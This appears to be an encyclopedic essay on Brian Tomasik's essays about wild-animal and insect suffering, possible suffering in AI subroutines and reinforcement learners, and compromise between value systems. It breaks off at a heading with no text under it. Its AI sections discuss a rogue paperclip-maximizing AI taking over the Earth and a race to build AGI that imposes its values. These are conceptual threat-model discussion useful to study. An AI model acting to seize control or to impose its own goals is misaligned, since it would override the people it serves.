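# Brian Tomasik's Essays on Reducing Suffering and Their Influence on AI Risk Priorities

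## 2005–2010: wild animals, insects and the turn to suffering

Brian Tomasik, born in 1987, is an American writer who has published essays on preventing suffering on his own website since the mid-2000s. The early essays are mostly about wild animals and insects. Later essays discuss the suffering that space colonization and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might create, and bargains between people whose values conflict. In 2013 Tomasik helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on suffering in the long-run future. Researchers now use the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering that would far exceed all suffering on Earth so far. The profile *Brian Tomasik* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes him as perhaps the person most responsible for establishing wild animal welfare as a field.

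### The site and the change of view

Tomasik's essays began in 2003 as 500-word journal entries, usually on a philosophical question, that an English teacher assigned his class every week. He kept writing them after the school year ended, according to his history page on *Essays on Reducing Suffering*. In summer 2005 he compiled the entries and sent them to a few friends. The following June he wrote to David Pearce, a British philosopher whose *Hedonistic Imperative* calls for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Pearce urged him to get a website and soon reserved a domain for him.

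The site's first title was "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism". Tomasik changed it in 2008 to "Essays on Reducing Suffering", partly because he no longer held the conventional form of utilitarianism and partly because the word put readers off. In 2014 he moved the site to a new domain, reducing-suffering, for much the same reasons. The site had only about 145 page views a day in 2013. Tomasik left his job as a software engineer at Microsoft that year.

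Utilitarianism in its usual form holds that the right act produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Before 2006 Tomasik was, in his own words, "a very ordinary utilitarian" who thought creating new happiness was a moral priority, even if it meant bringing new beings into existence. In 2006 he read Pearce on how bad suffering can be, and met a friend who believed that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. He came to agree that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture.

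That made his view a kind of suffering-focused ethics, which is any moral view that gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Negative utilitarianism is a strict form of it, in which the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Many people hold a suffering-focused view without being negative utilitarians. They may value happiness for its own sake but give agony far more weight, or accept duties unrelated to either.

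Magnus Vinding, who defends a suffering-focused view, argued for it briefly in a comment under Zach Groff's post *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019). If happiness and suffering are symmetrical, then relieving someone under torture is worth no more than raising a sleeping person to a corresponding height of joy, and most people would reject that. A common objection to the suffering-focused view concerns death, since the dead do not suffer. Vinding answers that death can count as a separate evil, and that ordinary utilitarianism also permits killing beings to replace them with happier ones. Only someone with a mixed view can give the first answer, because a strict negative utilitarian counts nothing except suffering.

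### The wild-animal argument

In July 2009 Tomasik published *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, at first under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst, and he kept revising it until 2020. Wild-animal suffering means the suffering of animals in nature from hunger, disease, predation and early death. The essay opens with how many animals this involves. The figures come from a companion page, *How Many Wild Animals Are There?*, where Tomasik lists his own rough ranges alongside figures from a 2018 survey by the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo.

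| Group | Tomasik's estimate | Bar-On and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| Livestock on land | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Birds | 1–4 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Fish | 10¹³–10¹⁵ or more | 10¹⁵ |
| Land arthropods (insects, mites and kin) | 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Nematode worms | 10²⁰–10²² | 10²¹ |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Tomasik points out, both sides drew on the same older papers for birds and land arthropods. The arthropod figure comes from C. B. Williams, who in 1960 used soil counts from one research station in southeast England to estimate five to ten animals per square centimetre. He multiplied this by the Earth's land area and reduced the result to 10¹⁸ to allow for the cold regions. The figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even if it is ten times too high, land arthropods outnumber people by more than ten million to one.

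Tomasik describes a zebra that takes five or six minutes to suffocate in a lioness's jaws, birds with salmonellosis, and bats starving through a bad year. Fear of predators can also do lasting damage. Researchers exposed mice to a cat for five minutes and found learning impairments weeks later. Tomasik accepts that evolution should keep an animal's ordinary days bearable enough for it to function. But once death is certain, how dying feels can no longer affect reproduction, so evolution does not select against agony at the end. He would give up several years of his own life to avoid the average death in the wild, and most wild animals have fewer years than that to weigh against their deaths.

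Biologists call a species "r-selected" when it produces very many offspring and invests little in each. According to the essay, a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. Suppose a female in a stable population lays 10,000 eggs, once in her life. On average, two of them grow up to replace the parents, and 9,998 die first. Many die as eggs and presumably feel nothing. If nine in ten never hatch, 998 of the 1,000 tadpoles still die before adulthood, which is 499 for every frog that survives to adulthood.

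Tomasik also considers whether a tadpole can suffer. He relies on a European Food Safety Authority report that proposed protecting fish and amphibians in experiments once they can feed independently. Young striped bass hunt plankton within days of hatching, and an average female produces nearly half a million eggs, so a good share of early deaths plausibly occur after that point. Since nearly all animals are small and short-lived, Tomasik concludes that nature probably contains more suffering than happiness.

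Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal liberation, had said that interfering with wildlife would more likely increase suffering than reduce it. Tomasik replies that few past interventions aimed at animal welfare, and that people already alter habitats on a vast scale, so someone should work out the effects. He accepts that large deliberate interventions could be disastrous with present knowledge, and instead wants activists to encourage research and spread concern for wild animals among receptive groups, such as philosophers and other animal advocates. He sees the main benefit in the far future, when this concern could dissuade our descendants from spreading wild animals to other planets or simulating them.

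Tomasik also writes in the essay that in some or even many cases "preventing existence may be the most humane option", the claim that has drawn the most hostility. He compares this with the usual argument against factory farming, that a broiler hen would be better off never having lived. He adds that many people value wilderness and that a movement against suffering should avoid making enemies of them.

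### Insects and the multiplication of small chances

Insects account for most of these totals, and nobody knows whether they feel anything. Tomasik notes in *The Importance of Insect Suffering* that insects struggle when trapped and that researchers have found pain sensors in a few species, including fruit flies. These sensors show that the body detects damage, but they don't show that the insect feels pain.

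Tomasik handles doubt about insect sentience with expected value, which multiplies probability by amount. Even if the chance that insects are sentient were only one percent (a figure chosen for illustration), the expected number of sentient insects in a population of 10¹⁸ would be 10¹⁶, more than a million for every human being.

How much each insect counts matters far more. Tomasik concedes that the argument weakens if the intensity of feeling depends on the amount of neural tissue, and on his population page he suggests a compromise of multiplying the number of animals by the square root of brain size. There he puts a dust mite's brain at about 2 × 10⁻⁸ cubic centimetres, against about 1,800 for a human. If all 10¹⁸ land arthropods had mite-sized brains and importance rose in proportion to brain size, together they would count for about 11 million people. Using the square root, they would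 count for about three trillion. With the one percent chance of sentience included, the range is from 110,000 people to four times the human population. No experiment could settle which weighting is right, because the choice is partly a moral one.

Another objection is to the use of expected value itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thinking insect suffering is the biggest deal in the world* observed that a reasonable person also gives some non-zero probability to the idea that characters in stories matter morally, but does not base every decision on it. On this view, some kinds of uncertainty require a method other than expected value. Tomasik argues in the 2009 essay that scientists seriously dispute whether insects feel pain, so the possibility is not that far-fetched and its probability should not be rounded down to zero.

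That reply works against the comparison with fictional characters but leaves a subtler difficulty, the "two-envelopes problem", which Tomasik later discussed in a separate essay. Someone might give even odds to two views: that an ant matters as much as a human, or that it matters a millionth as much. If a human's worth is fixed at 1, the ant's expected worth is about a half. If the ant's worth is fixed at 1 instead, the human's expected worth is about 500,000. The same uncertainty leads to conflicting conclusions because the two moral views share no common unit. The vast expected total is therefore a good reason to study insect sentience and take modest precautions, but a much weaker basis for ranking insects against people.

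### Does suffering predominate in nature?

Before Tomasik, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had offered a proof that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature, in the 1995 paper that proposed "welfare biology" as a science. Tomasik's essay quotes Ng's conclusion. Ng supposed that feelings use up some of an organism's limited resources, such as energy, and that natural selection leads to efficient use of those resources. Animals feel enjoyment when they succeed in reproducing and suffering when they fail, and selection favours the widest possible gap between the two. Ng concluded that where failures outnumber successes, total suffering must exceed total enjoyment.

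The proof contained a mistake. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Groff and Ng himself corrected it and found that the balance can go either way. Let *n* be the number of failures for each success. Every extra unit of cost on suffering has to be paid *n* times over, so efficient selection makes each failure hurt less than each success pleases. There are more sufferers and each suffers less, and which effect wins depends on the details. In the version the paper works out, with logarithmic returns, suffering exceeds enjoyment only when

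((α*M* + 1)(*n* + 1) / 2)ⁿ⁻¹ > *n*ⁿ

where *M* is the budget per animal and α sets how much feeling a unit of cost buys. With ten failures per success, suffering predominates once α*M* passes about 1.35; with a thousand, once it passes about 1.01. Neither quantity has a measured value for any species, so the corrected model gives no verdict on actual nature.

Groff said that suffering "may very well dominate" but denied that it must. He worried that many writings based the claim on the 1995 paper, or on several sources that all traced back to it. Tomasik had also worked with the model, and Groff and Ng cite him as "Dawrst (2009)" for an alternative way of writing the budget. He added a note on the error to his essay, though his main argument, which is based on painful deaths and short lives, does not depend on the theorem.

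The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit dispute that main case in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023). They argue that deaths by predation last minutes and that shock may dull the pain. Rats that encounter a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. Tomasik had already answered a similar argument. If endorphins eased death in the wild, he argued, they should also ease bad slaughter, which most animal-welfare scientists consider extremely painful. Browning and Veit's stronger objection is that the literature lists miseries and omits pleasures such as eating after hunger, play, warmth and exploration, some of which even an animal that dies young may have had.

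Browning and Veit also rework an example about cod. It assumes that a pair produces two million eggs, that a tenth of them hatch, and that each hatchling has a tenth of an adult's sentience and suffers for ten seconds before it dies. That comes to 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, of suffering. The two survivors live 16 years each. Even if their lives are barely pleasant, at 0.1 on a scale where the dying hatchlings' suffering rates 100, their pleasure outweighs that suffering. Browning and Veit put the margin at over eight to one, but their own inputs give about five to one. Either margin disappears if the hatchlings suffer for a little over fifty seconds instead of ten, and a hatchling that starves surely suffers for longer than that, though perhaps less intensely. The calculation also assumes that years of faint contentment can make up for seconds of agony in other animals, a trade-off Tomasik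 stopped accepting in 2006.

By 2026 the theoretical arguments on both sides had lost standing. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Lukas Gloor (2026) argued against drawing comfort from the correction and against the idea that selection reduces any suffering that is nearly unavoidable. Gloor finds this idea plausible for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and have little use for learning to protect their limbs. A baby sea turtle will probably die early too, but one that survives needs its limbs for decades, so selection should favor full pain in all hatchlings. Hunger does not fit the idea either, since an animal that stopped minding hunger would stop foraging. Gloor advises staying uncertain or studying the lives of representative animals closely. Groff, whom Gloor quotes, agrees that cost-balancing arguments deserve little weight.

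Close study of wild animal welfare has barely begun. In *The emerging field of wild animal welfare science*, Elliott, Graham and co-authors (2026) were still setting out the field's core principles. Abraham Rowe, who co-founded the research group Wild Animal Initiative, wrote in *Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale* (2026) that nobody can yet help wild animals at scale and be confident of doing good, because the science to predict and measure the effects is missing.

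How much this uncertainty weakens Tomasik's case depends on the reader's ethics. Vinding's comment to Groff notes that "suffering predominates" can mean either that there is more suffering than happiness or that the badness of the suffering outweighs the value of the happiness. A conventional utilitarian needs the first claim to be true before regarding fewer wild animals as an improvement, and the evidence does not establish it. Someone who thinks that no happiness outweighs extreme suffering needs only the premise that nature contains a great deal of extreme suffering, which hardly anyone in the debate denies.

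### First contact with AI risk

In the year of his ethical turn, Tomasik also discovered Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher of catastrophic risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American research group to which Tomasik later donated. The institute wanted to prevent a disaster from what the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion." Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that machines smart enough to improve themselves would soon far surpass human intelligence. In a talk on existential risks and AI at the institute's 2006 summit, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probably.

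In this literature, alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers or humanity want. A rogue AI is an advanced system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that humans no longer control. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could be deadly without malice, because people and everything they value are made of matter that could become paperclips, and its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

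On most moral views, a universe of nothing but paperclips is about as bad as outcomes get, because everything worthwhile is gone. But that universe would contain no suffering, so someone with Tomasik's values would worry instead about what the machine would build or run along the way.

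## 2011–2014: suffering from space colonization and inside AI systems

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argued that a paperclip maximizer intelligent enough to take over the Earth would have reasons to do science, perhaps with experiments on sentient creatures, and would need a great many intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. He first wrote the essay in December 2011 and revised it until 2019. Most of it is about a future that people still control, which also worried him.

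### Would colonizing space add to suffering?

Settlers could carry wildlife to other planets by making them habitable or by sending out capsules that start life there. Scientists with enormous computing power could repeatedly simulate evolution, including all the animals that die soon after birth. An advanced AI might also depend on huge numbers of internal programs that resemble the pain mechanisms in animal brains closely enough to suffer. Tomasik calls these suffering subroutines. He adds a category for unforeseen developments, and thinks it plausible that they will account for most future suffering.

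Tomasik estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. For most ways colonization could help, he could think of a way it could do at least as much harm. Pearce, for example, had proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, and most alien life may be bacteria or plants, whereas colonists could take animals with them from Earth.

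Tomasik's best argument is about energy. Life on a planet's surface uses a tiny fraction of its star's light. A civilization that captured more of it could run vastly more computation than biology does now. Even if that civilization rescued every suffering animal within reach, it would probably still increase total suffering, unless its computations contained extremely little. The argument therefore depends on whether computations can suffer. Spreading wildlife to other planets matters less to the argument, because making a planet habitable would take thousands of years and Tomasik expected digital intelligence to arrive well before that.

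The 70 percent figure is only the probability that suffering goes up, not an estimate of how much. It doesn't count happiness or any other positive value, so someone who cares about those could accept it and still favor colonization. It also doesn't count what suffering reducers might gain by bargaining with supporters of colonization.

Tomasik doubts that later generations would stop colonizing space even if it turned out badly. Some people argue that humanity should survive and spread in any case, because those generations will know more and can stop if colonization goes wrong. Tomasik thinks most people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would use it to create more minds, some of which would suffer terribly. This is a guess about the values of people who don't exist yet, and they could be more or less willing to create such minds than he expects.

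Another reply is that if humans stay home, less compassionate aliens may colonize the region. In Tomasik's example, compassionate humans would cause half as much harm as aliens, but there is a 50 percent chance that forces as harmful as the aliens would displace human values. Colonizing is then better only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come exceeds 75 percent.

### Programs that might suffer

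Tomasik coined the term "suffering subroutines" in 2011 and later wrote a full introduction to the idea on his website, Reducing Suffering. In programming, a subroutine is a set of instructions for one task, such as sorting a list of numbers. It takes an input and returns a result, so one can picture a sorting subroutine as a small agent whose only goal is a sorted list. Tomasik extends the word to the parts of any larger system, including the organs of a body and the players in a soccer team. He sees large differences in complexity between a soccer player, who obviously has feelings, and a sorting program, but no boundary at which feeling begins.

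He supports this with an argument from evolution. If sentience had switched on all at once, at some point two completely unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child, even though the brains of parents and children differ very little. That is a good argument against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that the simplest systems feel anything, because sentience could be zero in those systems and rise smoothly from there.

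Tomasik makes a more specific case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), which draws on global workspace theory. The theory holds that many unconscious processes in the brain work on incoming information and compete for attention. The winner broadcasts its message to the rest of the brain, which updates its memories and plans, and consciousness is this broadcast. In one computer model of the theory, the cycle repeats about ten times a second. Tomasik points out that news agencies and stock exchanges do something similar. When his character is asked whether he really thinks they are conscious, he says he doesn't know.

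Alice, the sceptic in the dialogue, objects that sentience was useful to competing animals, while the parts of an AI all serve the same goal. Tomasik replies that competition may be an efficient way to organize work even inside a single mind. An AI studying physics might divide the problem among many "research teams" and give more computing power to those that produce good results. Such teams could be complex enough to deserve concern. Their designers might also be able to motivate them with either pleasure or relief from discomfort.

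People don't feel the countless processes in their own brains suffering. Some philosophers still accept that a brain could have "hidden qualia", conscious experiences that its owner cannot notice or report. Tomasik compares this with other people's minds, which nobody perceives directly either. He also uses a thought experiment in which the citizens of China imitate a brain by passing signals over the telephone. If the right pattern of signals is enough for consciousness, the imitated brain could be happy and relaxed while the citizens who make it work are exhausted and miserable.

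The sedative midazolam stops patients from forming memories. German doctors told researchers that patients on the drug sometimes moaned or screamed during endoscopies, though most remembered nothing afterwards. This shows that people can suffer without remembering it. It is weaker evidence for hidden suffering in small parts of a brain, because these patients were whole people who were visibly in pain.

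If hidden suffering is possible, a simulated paradise could contain it. Processes inside its inhabitants' minds, or in the machines running them, might feel distress even if the inhabitants never did. Tomasik suggests that for someone who cares a lot about subroutines, the total amount of computation might predict future suffering better than how kindly a civilization treats its people.

### Twenty programs and one disk

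Counting such suffering is difficult even for someone who accepts all of this. Suppose 20 programs write to the same region of a hard disk, one after another. If each wants its own pattern of bits to stay there, 19 are frustrated and the last is satisfied, at least until the disk is thrown away. If each only wants the disk to hold some pattern, all 20 are satisfied for as long as the disk works. Tomasik adds that some preferences may have a time limit. If each program wanted its pattern to last only until it finished running, later changes to the disk would frustrate none of them.

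The number of frustrated preferences is 19 or 0 depending on the interpretation, although the same things happened to the disk. Tomasik's solution is to multiply the moral value of every interpretation by its plausibility and add up the results. Giving equal weight to "my pattern should stay" and "there should be some pattern" would produce an average of 9.5. But nothing about the disk requires equal weights, and Tomasik says that choosing the weights is subjective and partly moral.

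### Reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favors actions that lead to a higher total. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argued that existing programs of this kind deserve a very small amount of moral consideration. He reasoned that sentience comes in degrees and that these programs carry out simplified versions of brain processes that affect an animal's welfare.

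The evidence for the resemblance is quite detailed. Many of these programs learn from a prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the reward the program predicted from its old situation onward, *r* is the reward it just received, and *V*(*s*′) is the reward it predicts from its new situation onward. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the program predicted 5, receives 2 and now predicts 4 after discounting, the error is +1, and the program becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Bursts of dopamine in the midbrain follow the same pattern.

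However, dopamine isn't pleasure, as Tomasik stresses. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, its dopamine spikes at the cue, while the main pleasure still comes from eating. The brain also uses partly different regions for learning and for liking. The best-documented similarity between programs and animals is therefore in how they learn, and learning may not be what makes an experience good or bad.

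It is also unclear which of these programs would be suffering. Consider a program that balances a pole and receives 0 at each step while the pole stays up and −1 when it falls. Adding 10 to every reward changes these numbers to 10 and 9. Over a fixed number of steps, every strategy gains the same amount, so the program behaves exactly as before. It would be absurd to say that this turned a miserable program into a happy one. Tomasik considers whether pain might instead be what an agent tries to avoid, but a program that seeks a balanced pole is also avoiding a fallen one. He leaves the question open. He suggests that anyone who gives more weight to suffering than to happiness should treat this doubt as a reason to run fewer such programs.

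Even if learning programs matter morally, Tomasik thought each one matters very little. He guessed that each update in a fruit fly, which has 100,000 neurons, might count thousands of times more than an update in a learning program, though he admits that he made up the number. A computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly needs for one, so the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. He considered insects a far greater concern because they vastly outnumber such laptops.

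Tomasik remains undecided about even simpler processes. On Reducing Suffering, he writes that ordinary software barely moves him, and that if trying to do something were enough to count as wanting it, two electrons pushing each other apart would have preferences too. He thinks simulated animals would matter orders of magnitude more than ordinary software for the same amount of computation. But there may be orders of magnitude more ordinary software, so he doesn't know which would contain more suffering.

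### An unmet goal and a missing fact

In the LessWrong discussion *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, a commenter who had read Tomasik's introduction objected that failing to reach a goal need not feel like anything. A person can try something on a whim, fail, and not mind. Calling a program frustrated requires showing that it has a goal, that it cares about the goal, and that failure feels bad to it. The commenter thought Tomasik had assumed the last step. Another participant was unsure enough about consciousness to give some moral weight to "any computation at all". The first commenter replied that an AI able to reason about its own survival and redesign itself might have no use for pain.

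Tomasik anticipates part of the objection. In a network that chooses among several actions, he says, a part that votes for a losing action might have wanted to win, or it might only have been reporting how good its action looked. Telling which would require knowing more about the system. A program that changes its strategy after losing gives better evidence that it cared, and a human who recoils from a shock, cries out and avoids the place afterwards gives better evidence still. This is a sensible answer for complex agents, but by giving it he concedes most of the objection for the simplest ones, because a sorting program does almost none of these things.

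Tomasik's theory of consciousness raises a different problem. He thinks people apply the label "conscious" to some physical processes, much as they apply "table" to some objects, with no further fact to discover. In 2017 a researcher at the Qualia Research Institute, which looks for a mathematical description of experience, argued that this view left the Foundational Research Institute without a well-defined goal. If no definition of suffering is the correct one, the critic reasoned, two people who disagree about whether a machine suffers cannot settle the matter. The critic noted that one could even interpret a shaken bag of popcorn as a computer simulating torture, and that Tomasik and Yudkowsky disagree about whether animals suffer although both see the mind as computation.

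The institute's defenders replied that people talk sensibly about tables without an exact definition, and that some interpretations of a physical system are much more natural than others. This reply works for clear cases, such as a detailed simulation of a mammal in pain. The critic's objection is strongest for simple subroutines, which are all borderline cases and could be so numerous that the total suffering depends almost entirely on where people draw the line. The objection does not defeat the case for caution, because Tomasik also argues from the opposite assumption, that consciousness is a definite fact nobody can yet establish. On that assumption, the argument uses the probability that a program is conscious instead of its degree of consciousness.

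### Testing machines for consciousness

Researchers have since tried to make such judgments depend less on intuition. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts that a 2023 report by Butlin, Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories and checked AI systems for them. They concluded that no system of the time was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. The approach initially assumed that the right computations are enough for consciousness, no matter what carries them out. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) calls this premise critical because it allows a program's design to count as evidence.

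Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined 206 indicators with 13 views of consciousness. They gave every system a starting probability of one in six of being conscious, then updated it based on the evidence.

| System | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.49 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.006 |

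The evidence counted against ELIZA being conscious on all 13 views. This weakens the case that very simple programs are conscious, and it fits Tomasik's opinion that animals deserve far more concern. But the model can't rule out consciousness in simple programs, and small probabilities matter when there are many programs. Taken literally, a probability of 0.006 would mean six billion conscious programs among a trillion like ELIZA. Shiller and colleagues warn against reading the figures literally, because they chose the starting probability for illustration. If they had started at one in a million and the evidence had counted just as strongly, the result would be about 30,000 conscious programs.

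In 2014, Tomasik noticed a weakness in the indicators, which is that a very simple program can meet them in a crude sense. He imagined a program that checks whether its "mood" variable is set to "happy" or "sad" and then smiles or cries. It crudely reflects on its own emotions, but he would not call it conscious to any appreciable degree. Shiller and colleagues likewise say that a system can satisfy every view of consciousness in some fairly trivial way, and that nobody knows how strictly to apply theories developed for humans. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes experiments that measured indicators in purpose-built artificial agents. One measure, adapted from brain research, did not carry over straightforwardly, so the paper treats it as a probe that can fail rather than as confirmation. None of this work settles whether a hidden part of a larger program can suffer,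 which would require its experience to be unpleasant as well as conscious.

### Would a rogue AI be worse?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, written mostly in 2014, Tomasik considered whether, if machines can suffer, a typical rogue AI would cause more suffering than a "human-inspired" AI that carries some human values forward. He assigned each source of suffering a number in arbitrary units and called the numbers "made-up". Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented. He did not add up the columns, so the totals here are not his.

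| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would find crazy | −10 | |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for themselves | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
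| Making the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Human empathy makes experiments less harmful in the right-hand column, but humans also want more things that involve minds. A paperclip needs no further computation once it exists, whereas a simulated happy life has to keep running. Tomasik expected that most simulations people made for their own sake would not contain intense suffering. He still gave them −100 because there might be so many of them, and some might be violent games with conscious characters.

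The human-inspired AI comes out worse by 18.2 units, a very small margin for guesses like these. If the simulations that people value caused 80 units of suffering instead of 100, the human-inspired AI's total would be −208.2 and the rogue AI would be worse. Changing the rogue AI's −10 for crazy projects to −30 would also reverse the order, and Tomasik put a question mark after that entry. The largest entry for the rogue AI assumes that a machine could expand the universe, which may be impossible. Without that row, the human-inspired AI looks considerably worse, at −158.2 compared with −110 for the rogue AI.

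Tomasik adds qualifications that could matter more than any single entry. An AI whose goal was to minimize something, such as cancer, might want a smaller universe, which would change −100 to perhaps +50. He also worries about an AI that gets human values almost right. He writes that the analysis has "huge error bars". He also suggests that a paperclip maximizer's factories might, once built, be mostly mechanical and have little need for conscious workers.

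The comparison therefore does not reliably show whether people who mainly want to reduce suffering should work on preventing rogue AI. It does undermine the assumption that a future without humans would contain no suffering. Because it leaves out happiness, a conventional utilitarian could not use it alone to decide which AI to prefer, even if its numbers were accurate. Tomasik thought suffering reducers should stay involved in AI either way, for instance by encouraging designs that would do less harm if people lost control of them.

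He seems to have expected plenty of time for this. In the same essay he put the probability that humans would build human-level AI within some 300 years at about 75 percent, barring a major disaster. By late 2026 prominent AI developers expected it within a few years. His estimate covers the whole period, so an early arrival would not contradict it, but a 25 percent chance that 300 years would not be enough now looks much too high. In February 2015 Tomasik added a note that public concern about AI risk had come far sooner than he had imagined.

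## 2013–2014: the case for compromise between value systems

People who mainly wanted to reduce suffering were few, and had little hope of controlling an advanced AI themselves. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argued that they should bargain with groups that had different values, so that all would share control of the future instead of each trying to win all of it. He wrote that the essay "draws heavily from the ideas of Carl Shulman", a researcher on AI and the long-run future.

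### A race between two ideologies

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to build the first artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any intellectual work humans can. The winner will impose its values on everything within reach. The deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want far less suffering in nature, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

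The ecologists may care more about species variety than about the number of animals, and more about large animals than about termites. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every kind. They could also add lifelike robots, or simulations of wildlife that leave out the suffering. If the ecologists value this outcome at 60 percent of a full win, both sides get 60 percent for certain instead of an average of 50 percent.

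The gain comes entirely from tailoring the offer. If the ecologists valued every animal equally and didn't value robots, removing 60 percent of the animals would leave them with a value of 40 out of 100. The two sides' values would then always add up to 100, and an even split would be worth the same as the race.

### When a share is better than a gamble

The general condition is simple to state. Let *u*(*x*) be the value a group places on controlling a share *x* of the future's resources, with *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. Suppose *u* is concave, which means that each additional bit of control adds no more value than the one before. If the group has a probability *p* of winning everything, then

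*u*(*p*) = *u*(*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 0) ≥ *p* · *u*(1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(0) = *p*

The left side is the value of a guaranteed share *p*, and the right side is the value of fighting. If *u*(*x*) is the square root of *x*, for example, a group with a 1% chance of winning would value a guaranteed 1% share at 0.1, ten times as much as the gamble. Tomasik's extreme case is an egoist who only wants one immortal copy of herself. That would take almost none of the universe's resources, so a deal would be nearly as good for her as total victory.

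Some agents would refuse to compromise. One example is an agent that thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size, and that could build a brain out of all the matter *M* within reach. A 50 percent chance of getting all the matter is worth *M*²/2 to this agent. Half the matter for certain is worth (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4, so it prefers to fight. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

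An agent whose value rises in proportion to its resources is indifferent between the share and the gamble, but it can still gain from trade if it needs different resources from its rival. A paperclip maximizer wants planets for their iron and carbon, while a faction that wants to run happy simulations needs stars for energy. Suppose the maximizer gets 90 percent of its value from planets and 10 percent from stars, and the faction the reverse. Splitting both resources evenly gives each side 50 percent of its possible value. If the maximizer takes all the planets and the faction takes all the stars, each gets 90 percent.

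### Paying others to avoid suffering

Tomasik saw suffering reducers as natural buyers in such a market. They would want some computing power to study how to reduce suffering, but would not want to fill the cosmos with anything, so they could give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled. In exchange, other factions would replace programs containing suffering subroutines with ones that do not suffer, even if the replacements needed slightly more resources. He compared this to paying a factory to pollute less.

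Suppose the other factions expect 90 percent of all resources and the kinder programs make them 2 percent less productive. The suffering reducers could make up that loss by giving them just under 2 percentage points of their own 10. But if the kinder programs were half as productive, full compensation would take another 90 percent of all resources, and the suffering reducers have only 10. Tomasik's example of a robotics company shows a less demanding kind of deal. The company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that causes them conscious suffering, and campaigners want it banned. The two sides agree to allow the algorithm only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need.

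Suffering reducers do have a problem that the egoist doesn't, because she can ignore what her neighbors do once she has her copy. Suffering reducers give up stars in exchange for a promise about how others will use their resources, and each star they give up is another place where someone could break that promise.

### Power and those who have none

No side will accept less than it expects from fighting, so Tomasik starts from each side's chance of winning. The political scientist James Fearon had made the same point about states deciding whether to go to war. Many divisions usually satisfy both sides, and one way to choose among them is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains over fighting. Tomasik works through a case where the ecologists have an 80 percent chance and the welfarists 20 percent, with this formula for the best available deals:

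ecologists' value = 100 − (welfarists' value)² / 100

The product is largest when the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88, gains of 14 and 8. With even odds, the same formula gives about 61 and 63. Tomasik notes that other bargaining solutions satisfy different intuitions about fairness. With three or more factions, some might break away and make a separate deal.

Tomasik concedes that such bargains follow the rule that "might makes right", and sees no way to avoid this. Animals and suffering programs have no power to bargain, so their interests count only as far as someone with power cares about them. In one of his examples, Farmer Joe believes that Black Americans should be slaves. Tomasik says a compromise with Joe would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because Joe's opponents are so much stronger. By the same reasoning, a compromise made when slaveholders were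 the stronger side would have kept most of slavery.

A small movement may therefore do better to wait. Tomasik thought concern for wild animals could grow a lot, and he would not accept a poor deal early. He compared this to a startup deciding whether to sell. In 2010 the shopping site Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google, and two years later the company was worth less than that.

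### Making a deal hold

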